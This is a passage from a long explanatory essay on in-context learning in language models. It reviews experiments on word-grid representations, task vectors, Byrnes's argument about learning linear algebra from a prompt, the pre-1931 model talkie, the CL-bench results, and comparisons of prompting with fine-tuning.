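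An induction head that matches only identical words couldn't do this. But the model already knew from training that a dog is like a cat, so it could have copied a looser pattern, in which a food tends to follow an animal. This would still be a useful generalisation because the rule came from the prompt, even though the categories came from training. Hosseini and colleagues measured how straight the path of the model's internal values was from word to word, and found that it became straighter as predictions improved. In question-and-answer prompts, such as those asking for a country's capital, the path through the answers didn't straighten consistently with more examples. They didn't alter the values to test whether straightness affects predictions.

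### Using the map for something else

The dispute so far concerns a single task, continuing the walk. A person who had worked out the grid could also say which word lies two places below "apple". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models can use their representation of the grid flexibly, for other tasks like this one, or whether the representation is inert.

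They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion. The words lay on a square grid or along a line, with 16 or 25 words in each. As in the original experiment, the representations generally came to match the grid or line as the models read more text.

Lepori and colleagues began with a small change to the original task. In one version, the model continued a walk that formed the start of its own reply. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The correct answer was the same, but a few formatting markers now separated it from the last word of the walk. Across 1,000 random arrangements of the words for each model and layout, the models reliably gave a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second. Their representations matched the grid or line about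 equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second. Giving the models a longer walk didn't solve the problem.

Induction heads would explain this. When a model continues a walk directly, the last position holds the word whose earlier neighbours it needs to copy. After the formatting markers, the last position holds a marker, and a head that looks for what followed earlier copies of that marker won't find a grid word. The model would first have to retrieve the last word of the walk. If it were reading its answers from a map of the grid, a delay of a few tokens should matter much less.

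The other task, adaptive world modelling, requires the model to use the map for a new purpose. The prompt contains a walk followed by examples of a rule that links one position with another. On the line apple, car, bird, water, the rule "two steps along" would give the examples "apple" to "bird" and "car" to "water". The model then has to apply the rule to a word that wasn't among the examples. Lepori and colleagues assigned words to positions at random, so the words' ordinary meanings don't help. On a grid, the walk alone doesn't show which way is down, since the grid could be turned or flipped, but the examples do.

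Most prompts gave ten examples, with rules that moved one step, two steps or, on the larger grid, two down and one across. All four open models did poorly, scoring at best about 40%, on the smaller grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For a one-step rule, 40% isn't much, because the answer always appears next to the question word somewhere in the walk, and a model that picked one of those neighbours at random would be right 33% of the time on the smaller grid. On a line of 16 words it would be right 53% of the time, since the word at the starting end has only one neighbour and the other 14 possible question words have two, giving $(1+14\times0.5)/15$. The two-step rule is a fairer test, because the right answer never comes directly after the question word.

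The models might have failed because they couldn't learn the rule from examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit map that listed each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid. So the rule was not the main obstacle, at least for the better models.

The models may have failed because much of their representation of the grid was missing where they needed it to work out the rule. Neighbouring words had similar representations in the walk, but the similarity was weaker when the same words appeared in the examples. This also fits the copying account, in which a word picks up traces of its neighbours because they have just appeared before it. On that account, the similarity would weaken in the examples because the word that comes before is usually not a neighbour.

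The models may not have connected the examples to the walk, so Lepori and colleagues put three completed problems of the same kind, on the same grid, at the start of the prompt. Performance remained poor. A longer walk didn't help Gemma-3-27B either. The researchers conclude that these models make little use of representations formed in context. They suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might help, because few layers remain to use structure that appears late in a forward pass.

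### Models that write out their reasoning

A model that writes a chain of thought can also build a map as text in its context by going through the walk, listing each word's neighbours, and putting words with only two neighbours in the corners.

Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to four reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), using walks of 1,500 words on the grids and 1,500 pairs of neighbours on the lines. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, while the GPT-5 models set their own reasoning length. Many did much better than the open models, particularly on lines with one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

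The models' main difficulty was building an accurate map from the walk. When given an explicit map, both Gemini models scored almost perfectly, so they could easily learn the rules and apply them. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size, but this test was lenient because a description could count as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. The reasoning models did better on the rule task when told the grid's size and that the examples linked positions on it, but they still made errors.

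Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning generally worsened its results, but turning off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes greatly improved its results, especially when it only had to predict the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues suggest that faulty written reasoning may have overridden better information in the model's internal representations, but they can't check this because the model is closed.

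All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so these failures may not apply to newer ones. The better results on lines also show that the failures aren't a fixed limit of language models. Most of the reasoning models predicted the next word on grids well, which shows that a model can predict the next word in a walk and still lack a map it can use.

### Structure that does affect answers

In other experiments, structure that forms as a model reads a prompt affects its answers. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reverse dictionary task, mainly with Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt contains descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model should answer "moon". The model was right 75% of the time with one example pair and 88%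 with 24.

From the middle layers on, differences between concepts lay mostly in a shared set of directions, which Xu and colleagues call a conceptual subspace. To test whether the model uses this subspace, they corrupted part of the prompt, then restored only the subspace's values from an uncorrupted run. At the best layers, this recovered 91% of the lost performance when the corrupted part was the descriptions in the examples, and 98% when it was the final description. Restoring the same number of random directions recovered far less.

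They also removed only the subspace, which more than halved the probability of the right word at the most sensitive layers. The model didn't fail completely, so it must have other ways to reach the answer. When they kept only the subspace, performance was nearly unchanged at most layers. They could also take the difference between two concepts from a prompt with one set of examples, add it to the model's values in a prompt with another set, and shift the answer from one concept to the other.

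The representation therefore has an effect, but the model already had the concepts in it, such as the moon, before it read the prompt. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, found that once the prompt contained about 24 examples, the relations among the concepts were almost the same whichever examples were used. Since different examples led to almost the same structure, they were probably drawing it out of the weights, not creating it. The model also did not always copy labels from the prompt. When the only example paired the description it was asked about with a meaningless label, the model repeated that label, but when the prompt also contained enough correct examples of other concepts, it usually gave the right word instead.

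Examples can also produce a compact representation of a task, called a task vector. In 2023, Roee Hendel and two colleagues showed that a model's internal values from just before it answers can replace the examples. Suppose a prompt gives several pairs of opposites, such as "true" and "false". A researcher saves the values at the last colon before the answer and inserts them at the same point in a new prompt that contains "hot" but no examples. If the model answers "cold", the saved values must have represented the task.

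In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the point in a prompt at which these vectors form. They used Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and 14 simple tasks, including translation, finding opposites and naming capitals. A simple classifier could identify the task from the model's internal values at almost any formatting mark after the first full example. But values from most of those positions didn't make the model perform the task in a new prompt, and only those at the colon directly before an answer did so reliably. More examples generally produced better vectors, although the model didn't keep the vector active between answers.

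Li and colleagues describe the readable signal as inert and the task vector as active and "just-in-time". Their data show a slightly less sharp contrast, since values from the colon after "Q" partly worked when inserted at the colon before the answer. Vectors also failed on two counting tasks, recovering less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples. When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the vector usually covered only the first. The model may represent such a task across several positions, so that no single vector can capture it.

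This work shows why reading information out of a model at one position is poor evidence about what the model uses there. It also gives a possible reason for the failures on the grid, because a representation may need to form again at the point where the model uses it. But the tasks were again familiar. A vector for finding opposites helps a model select an ability it acquired in training.

### Which tests the changes pass

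The table applies the first three of the five tests for having a concept.

| Structure | Evidence from | Readable? | Affects answers? | Usable in other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word grid or line, open models | Park and colleagues; Kowalyshyn and colleagues; Lepori and colleagues | Yes | Partly, but copying explains much of the success | Rarely |
| Word grid or line, reasoning models | Lepori and colleagues | Unknown, as the internal values are private | Unknown | Sometimes for lines, poorly for grids |
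| Hidden grid of related words | Hosseini and colleagues | Only indirectly | Likely, but nobody intervened | Not tested |
| Familiar objects | Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only with other examples of the same task |
| Familiar tasks | Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, just before an answer | Not tested |

The representations that most clearly affect answers are of things the models had already learned. The word grid was new to them, but they hardly use their representation of it elsewhere. The small algebra model that binds letters to new roles is a partial exception, because changing its internal values changed its answers, though its developers had trained it only on that kind of binding. These results don't rule out a model that forms a new concept from a prompt and uses it freely, but so far the grid experiments show at most that models can form one.

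Adaptive world modelling comes closest to passing the fourth test, building further ideas on a concept, because a system can interpret "two steps down" only if it already represents the grid. All of these structures fail the fifth test, persistence, because they disappear once the text leaves the context.

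## Can a model reason with ideas its training data lacked?

The word grid was small, with at most 25 places and one kind of link between them, and the models already knew all the words. A subject like linear algebra should be much harder to pick up from a prompt, because most of its ideas make sense only in terms of the others. Steven Byrnes, who used linear algebra as his example of interdependent concepts, predicts that a language model couldn't do it. In March 2026 he noted that nobody had run the experiment he has in mind. The closest experiments so far used weak models or modest ideas, so both sides still rely heavily on argument.

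### The linear algebra thought experiment

Imagine that a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a collection of text and trains a language model on the rest. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes expects the model to fail. His reasoning, as he explained it to readers of his essay, goes roughly like this:

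1. The ideas of linear algebra explain one another, so a typical textbook sentence connects one unfamiliar thing to another.
2. A learner therefore has to understand some ideas before others. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't know how a matrix multiplies a list of numbers.
3. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in order.
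4. The weights are the same in the next pass, so the model is no better prepared for the textbook than it was before.
5. Anything the model has written in the meantime is only more text, like extra pages in the textbook.
6. Each pass therefore has to make sense of the subject anew, and it has too few layers to do so. Written reasoning can't replace learning in the weights.

A standard fact from an early chapter illustrates the first two premises. Adding twice the first row of a matrix to its second row has the same effect as multiplying by a certain other matrix:

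$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\5&8\end{pmatrix}$$

Someone can check this in a few seconds if she knows what a matrix is and how to multiply two of them, but if she doesn't, she can't learn either idea from the sentence.

The sixth premise needs a qualification, because a new pass can use the KV cache, so it doesn't start from nothing. But the cache entries at layer 10 contain the results of only the nine layers below, and only layer 10 of the new pass can read them, so the cache saves work without adding sequential steps.

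Byrnes contrasts this with a woman who studies the same books for several months. Her notes help her because her brain changed while she wrote them. He argues that if she could send the notes back to herself on the first day, they would be about as useful as another unread textbook.

### A separate claim about imitation

Byrnes's essay mainly makes a different claim, that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. Suppose a program teaches itself Atari Breakout over a million rounds, changing its weights as it goes, and a developer trains a transformer to predict its moves. Byrnes thinks the transformer may learn to play like the program at a given stage. But with its weights frozen, the transformer won't keep improving over the next ten million moves as the program would. To do that, it would have to run the program's whole learning procedure inside its activations.

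He suggests that the developer could end the records before the program has mastered the game, train the transformer on them, and test whether it later plays better than the best play in those records. If it only matches that play, it may have learned the game from the records without learning how to learn.

Byrnes's claim about imitation could be right even if his linear algebra argument is wrong. The imitation claim doesn't cover abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than imitation, while the linear algebra argument applies to any frozen transformer, however it was trained. Byrnes connects the two with a broader view that, in practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run those steps and actually change the weights. If he is right, no kind of training could teach a frozen model to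 do the same thing in its activations.

Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of training while processing a prompt, as in the regression experiments, where each attention layer performed one step of gradient descent. At that rate, a model with 96 layers could perform about 96 steps in one forward pass. People take weeks or months to learn linear algebra, and he thinks this requires far more than 96 steps, each depending on the last.

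### Can a model's notes make up for fixed weights?

One reader objected to the third premise. A model can write down a result that took all its layers to compute, and the first layer can use that result in the next pass. The number of sequential steps is therefore no longer limited to the number of layers. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens could take up to 96,000 sequential steps.

For example, suppose a text contains $a=3$, $b=a+4$, $c=2b$ and $d=c-5$, and that looking up one letter's value and doing the arithmetic takes two layers. The model then has $b$ after two layers, $c$ after four and $d$ after six, so a four-layer model can't compute $d$ in one pass. But if it writes "b = 7", that value is available from the first layer of the next pass, and the model can then write "c = 14" and "d = 9".

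This works because "7" contains everything about $b$ that later steps need. The disagreement is largely about whether any text could do the same for "matrix". A single token carries little information, at most 16 bits if the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, whereas GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers at every layer. A model can write many tokens, but it must then read them all and reconstruct their combined meaning.

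The same reader argued that, for the next token, there isn't much difference in principle between changed weights and a changed cache. Suppose the model writes a clear explanation of matrices. Its early layers might form a compact representation of the idea at the full stop that ends the explanation, and later tokens could retrieve it whenever matrices came up. The theorem of Dherin and colleagues gives the argument some support, since it shows that any context has the same effect as some change to the weights, though the change differs from token to token. Another reader pointed out that early-layer cache entries have been through very little processing, and those in the first layer come almost directly from individual tokens. So the full stop could hold a useful summary only if a few layers were enough to understand the explanation, which Byrnes doubts.

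Reinforcement learning might help if developers rewarded a model for writing notes that later improve its answers. The model might then learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several analogies for the same idea, or to notice when an explanation hasn't worked and look for another. The reader who proposed this admitted that current models are bad at it and that the process could be very inefficient, though human progress in linear algebra was also slow and messy.

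Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so another one in the model's own words changes little. He thinks even the notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed matrix algebra in the 1850s, wouldn't help. In his view, no text could explain eigenvectors within a single forward pass to a model that hadn't been trained on linear algebra. His critic came to consider such a text somewhat less plausible, but still plausible for a model in the near future.

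This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a model's own notes have some special power. But it asks too much of a single pass, which doesn't have to understand eigenvectors and only has to produce a useful next token. Suppose the question is whether the matrix

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

stretches the pair $(1,1)$ without changing its direction. The model can copy the multiplication rule from the book and write "4×1 + 1×1 = 5", then "2×1 + 3×1 = 5", then "both numbers are five times larger, so yes". Each line requires only a lookup and some arithmetic, which the weights already supply.

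Byrnes wouldn't count this as understanding. He grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation by following rules in its context, as a clerk might work through a calculation without knowing its purpose. But he doubts that the model could choose which calculations were worth doing without a rule to follow. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the number of layers, and only an experiment can settle it.

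He offers some indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which they would have less reason to do if models could learn new concepts from a prompt. People doing unusual work report that models give confused answers and fall back on familiar ideas, and models often perform poorly on large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits simpler explanations. Better training data improves almost everything a model does, and private codebases are difficult partly because they are long.

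Success on ordinary work wouldn't refute Byrnes's view either. When a reader mentioned programming tasks that take people eight hours, Byrnes answered that a model has probably read more than two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a hundred years of nonstop reading. He thinks someone with that experience could do the tasks without learning anything new. Evidence against his view therefore has to come from ideas missing from the training data.

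### What complexity theory settles

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one forward pass. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel rounds. The number of gates, the circuit's simple parts, grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, such as its square or cube. Some gates check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. TC⁰ includes multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list.

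Keeping track of five cups through a series of shuffles probably takes more rounds of computation as the number of shuffles grows. If the cups start as ABCDE, swapping the first two and then moving the first cup to the end gives ACDEB. Doing the same two moves in the opposite order gives CBDEA, so the order matters. No one knows a way to work out the result of any number of shuffles in a fixed number of rounds. Most theorists believe none exists, although they haven't proved it.

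Such a limit may matter little in practice. Combining the shuffles in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes about ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and about twenty for a million. A 96-layer model might have enough layers for any list a person would give it. The theorem describes inputs that grow without end, so it doesn't show whether 96 layers are enough for a linear algebra textbook.

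Chain of thought removes the formal limit. In the cups example, a model can write the new arrangement after each shuffle, so each pass has to work out only one easy move. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that if the number of written tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Those include training a neural network for a reasonable number of steps. A frozen transformer could therefore, in principle, train a network on a textbook by writing out each step of gradient descent, then use the resulting weights to answer questions.

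This would be impractically slow, because a single update to a network with 13 billion weights would require writing at least 13 billion numbers. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist for the transformer, not that training would find them. Complexity theory therefore refutes the idea that fixed weights make new reasoning impossible in principle, but it neither supports nor refutes Byrnes's claim about practice. The reasoning models that had to work out a hidden grid from a walk could write thousands of tokens, and most still made many mistakes, even though the grid is a far simpler structure than linear algebra.

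### A model from 1930

One way to keep an idea out of a model is to train it only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Linear algebra predates 1931, so talkie can't be used for Byrnes's exact experiment, but the modern computer and its programming languages came later.

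Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples in a prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Each prompt contained several other Python functions as examples, followed by a description of the function to write. For comparison, they gave the same test to models of the same design trained on modern web text, which includes a lot of code.

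They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right, a measure called pass@100. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

A model that is right only once in a hundred attempts would get credit 63% of the time, and one that is right once in a thousand would get credit 10% of the time. The measure is useful for detecting the first signs of an ability, but a problem counted as solved may be one the model nearly always gets wrong.

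The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training. All their correct answers were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

The best of these answers was a decoder for a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, wrapping from "z" to "a", and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the encoder turns "y" (24) into $24+5=29$, which wraps round to 3, or "d". To reverse this, the decoder computes $3-5=-2$, which wraps round to 24, or "y". Talkie wrote a correct decoder by copying the encoder and changing the plus sign to a minus sign.

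Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may well have some idea of them, since old books discuss ciphers and arithmetic primers explain that subtraction undoes addition. But over 100 attempts, a model that copied the example with occasional random errors would also sometimes change the plus to a minus. Comparing how often the model made this change with how often it made other small changes would help distinguish understanding from random error.

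Even if talkie understands inverses, it learned them in training and used Python as a new notation for them. The same is true of most of the test, because the easy problems involve numbers, letters and lists. The idea of a program wasn't entirely absent from the period either, as Ada Lovelace had published step-by-step instructions for Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine in 1843. The result is therefore modest evidence that a model can write simple expressions in an unfamiliar language, but it doesn't show that a model can take in a new system of ideas.

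The failures are hard to interpret too. Byrnes would expect them, but talkie is also weaker than modern models in ways unrelated to programming. Much of its training text came from automatic scans of old pages. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie scored lower on standard tests than a modern twin trained with the same amount of computation, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half the gap. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, which suggests that talkie's general abilities are reasonable for its size.

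Keeping later knowledge out was also difficult. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect such text, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion version also learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This probably made little difference to the programming test, because the model could do so little, but it would matter a great deal if a future model did well.

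The conversational version of talkie is less suitable for such tests than the base model because Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models in its later training, one to judge its answers and another to generate practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this affected its behaviour, and an earlier version began to answer in the style of internet lists.

### Rediscovering relativity

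Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a general test of this kind, which requires an AI system to rediscover a known scientific breakthrough by itself. They leave open how to choose the breakthroughs, how to assemble what people knew beforehand and how many discoveries a system should have to make. They also expect contamination by later knowledge to be a serious problem.

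A cutoff date doesn't guarantee that the important idea is missing from the training data, even if no later text leaks in. In 1907, Einstein published his principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and he returned to it in a 1911 paper on how gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved space also existed by then. A complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include much of what made general relativity possible. A model trained on it would still have a great deal to work out, but it would have more than Newton's physics to build on.

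This matters because some researchers think the starting assumption is the hard part. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He doubts that it could form them, because the data of the time gave little reason to. Newton's physics worked extremely well, and astronomers had attributed a small oddity in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet. He thinks a system that only minimised its prediction error would also have settled on a planet.

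Zahavy therefore expects a model given the new idea to reason well from it, whereas Byrnes expects the model to fail if the idea belongs to a web of concepts that its weights lack. However, today's models were trained on a century of work on relativity, so even if one derived the theory from Einstein's assumptions, that would do little to show who is right.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 (2026) attempts to test a model with old training data on physics. The model's training included reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests more than what a model can do with fixed weights. A grader who knows the modern answer passes on some of that knowledge with every score. Even a pass or fail can convey up to one bit, so 10,000 graded attempts could add as much as 10,000 bits of guidance to the weights. That is enough to steer a model towards a particular theory without stating it. If such a model succeeded,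 researchers would have to separate what it worked out on its own from what it learned from the scores.

### New material for modern models

The alternative is to give a strong modern model something its training data happened to lack. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues did this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. They put material from a grammar book in the prompt and asked models to translate between Kalamang and English. The better models produced partly correct translations, which many people took as evidence that a model could learn a language by reading its grammar.

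In a 2024 reanalysis, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the book's grammar explanations and its translated example sentences separately. Nearly all the improvement came from the translated sentences. The models had benefited from the prompt mostly by matching new sentences with similar ones, as the induction heads do with word pairs. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about what a current one could do with the same book. It does show that a test needs questions that can't be answered from the examples alone.

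*CL-bench* is a much larger test of learning from supplied material. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and experts spent about 20 hours on each context. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, changed some real facts and definitions, and took the rest from recent or obscure sources. The tasks require the context, since a model without it solved fewer than 1% of them.

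Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, who developed the benchmark, tested ten models in their reasoning modes. On average, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks. The table gives the results for the two best.

| What the context contains | Example | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | A fictional country's laws and past cases | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| A system of rules | A new game or programming language | 23.7% | 19.0% |
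| A procedure | A manual for new equipment | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| Data or a simulation | Records from which to infer a law | 18.1% | 15.1% |

These scores look very low partly because *CL-bench* counts a task as solved only if the model satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 16.6 items. A model can therefore get most of the new material right and still fail three tasks out of four. If it satisfied each item independently with probability $p$, it would solve about $p^{16.6}$ of the tasks, so a score of 23.7% would correspond to $p\approx0.92$. This is only a rough guide, because real items aren't independent and some tasks have far more of them than others.

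Many of the failures also have little to do with new ideas. Between 33% and 46% of each model's failed answers broke an explicit instruction about format. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from an unfamiliar manual. The user asked for a command that would bypass the safety checks, and the model correctly rejected the request because the manual contained no such command. But its alternative plan didn't use everything it had read. It left out a compulsory request for airspace, along with the drone's number and the destination.

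*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements for answers on the benchmark to something in the task or its context, and 71.6% were stated outright. So the models usually have the information they need. Twelve existing methods for helping models use a context gave only limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt. The models may fail because they don't understand the material, or because they lose track of long lists of requirements.

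Two results bear more directly on Byrnes's argument. First, the models did worse when they had to infer a law from data than when the text gave them the rules, which fits the earlier finding that models often fail to state the rule behind a set of examples. Second, more written reasoning helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse on several kinds of task. If writing notes were an effective way to understand new material, one might expect a larger gain. But even the low setting allows some reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models do without any.

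All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. But a higher score wouldn't settle the dispute, because new knowledge can consist of familiar concepts. A fictional legal system has courts, contracts and precedents, and one of the physics tasks concerns charged particles in a magnetic field. Anyone who already understands law or physics only has to learn the particular facts. *CLBench-V* (2026), a similar test that includes images and charts, tries to separate these cases with three levels, which cover finding evidence in the context, applying new information, and acquiring knowledge that the context defines. The levels help show where a model fails, but even the third doesn't require the kind of interdependent concepts that Byrnes describes.

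### A decisive test

Shannon's theory of information would be a good subject for a model like talkie. He published it in 1948, and it needs only probability and logarithms, which any educated reader in 1930 could have known. It also builds on itself. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures the average amount of information in a message. For a source that sends A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, it is

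$$\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac14\log_2 4=1.5\text{ bits}.$$

Later chapters use entropy to calculate how far a message can be compressed and how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. A tester could ask questions that the textbook doesn't answer, with later questions building on earlier ones. Calculating an entropy would show only that the model could follow a formula. To design a code for an unfamiliar kind of noise and explain why no code could do much better, the model would have to combine several of the new ideas.

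Even this subject isn't completely new. Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had proposed a logarithmic measure of information in 1928, and physicists had used a similar formula for heat since the nineteenth century. So the tester would also have to ask the same questions without the textbook, to find out how far the model could get on its own, and count only the improvement when it has the textbook.

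The weights would have to stay fixed throughout. That excludes reinforcement learning on the subject and methods such as Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a small change to the weights. General training in reasoning would be fair as long as it used other subjects. Without that training, the model might fail only because it had never learned to work through a long problem.

A second copy of the model should be fine-tuned on the same textbooks, ideally with plenty of exercises. Comparing the two copies would make a failure much easier to explain.

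| Textbooks in the context | Fine-tuning on the textbooks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Byrnes is right about this subject, unless the model simply handles long texts badly |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Byrnes is wrong about this subject |
| Fails | Fails | The model is too weak, or the material is too thin |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fine-tuning stored the material in a form the model can't retrieve |

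To deal with the exception in the first row, the tester could give the model an equally long textbook that includes invented facts about a subject the model already knows. If the model used those facts well, the length of the text wouldn't explain its failure on Shannon's theory.

To test Byrnes's claim about notes separately, a tester could let the model work on the subject for a long time, then give its notes and the textbooks to a fresh session. Byrnes predicts that the notes would help very little, while his critics predict that good notes would let the new session start from a better position. The tester could also compare models with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. If too few layers are the obstacle, the deeper models should do better, especially when the models aren't allowed to write out their reasoning.

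Such a test needs a vintage model that can reason well, and talkie can't yet write more than a line or so of original code. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT, though even that model might be too weak. A model trained on modern text with a single subject removed could be much stronger. But linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics and computer science, so removing it would also remove much of the text from which a model learns to reason about mathematics.

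## What does training add that a prompt does not?

Byrnes expects a model to understand linear algebra after training on the textbooks but not after reading them in its prompt. Researchers have made the same comparison with small sets of invented facts and found that the prompt usually works better. A model can draw conclusions from a sentence in its context that it can't draw after fine-tuning on that sentence. Training works better when the evidence is spread over thousands of examples, or when a model has to find out by trial and error what works.

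### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as Daphne Barrington being the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". The models could then produce the film's title when given her name, but failed in the other direction. The researchers called this the reversal curse and found something similar in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 correctly identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

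This is largely because gradient descent raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Training on a sentence that begins with Barrington's name makes the film's title more probable after her name, but does little to make her name more probable after the title. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use attention to locate the title and retrieve the name that goes with it.

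*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. On the celebrity data, the model had to choose the right name from four. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, which is much worse than guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model picked those names whatever the question.

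The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, perhaps because simple word association is enough for some syllogisms, but prompting did much better.

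The most demanding test used a system of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. The system copied real relations, for example that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The training material was 2,200 short documents. Prompting still did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts in the system supported the same conclusions. Neither method did well on categories whose parent category was the only fact given in the documents.

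A model can therefore use a prompt to reason about a fairly large system of unfamiliar words, which is some evidence against Byrnes's view. But the system was structured like ordinary knowledge about animals, so the model had to match new words to a familiar kind of hierarchy. A student of linear algebra also has to learn new kinds of relations.

### Training on the model's own conclusions

If a model can draw conclusions in context but not from its weights, a developer can have it draw them in context and then train it on the results. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. They gave the model single sentences and asked it to rephrase and reverse them. They also gave it the whole dataset together with one document, and asked what followed from that document given the rest of the data. They then added the model's answers to the fine-tuning data.

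Adding the extra sentences to the fine-tuning data raised performance on the celebrity reversals to about the level of prompting, and above it in many of the tests on the large system of facts. The extra sentences contained only what the original data already implied, but in a form that next-token training could use.

So part of the disadvantage of fine-tuning comes from the data rather than from a limit on what weights can hold. The experiments used one model from 2024, and the nonsense words may have made prompting look worse than it would with realistic names. The reversal curse, however, has appeared in several models.

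### A hidden fact that no document states

Fine-tuning did better than prompting in an experiment where the model had to combine many small clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents giving distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Istanbul as 2,300 kilometres, and another its distance from Seoul as 9,000. A single distance only places it somewhere on a circle around the known city. Three distances are usually enough to identify it, in this case as Paris, but no document contained all three.

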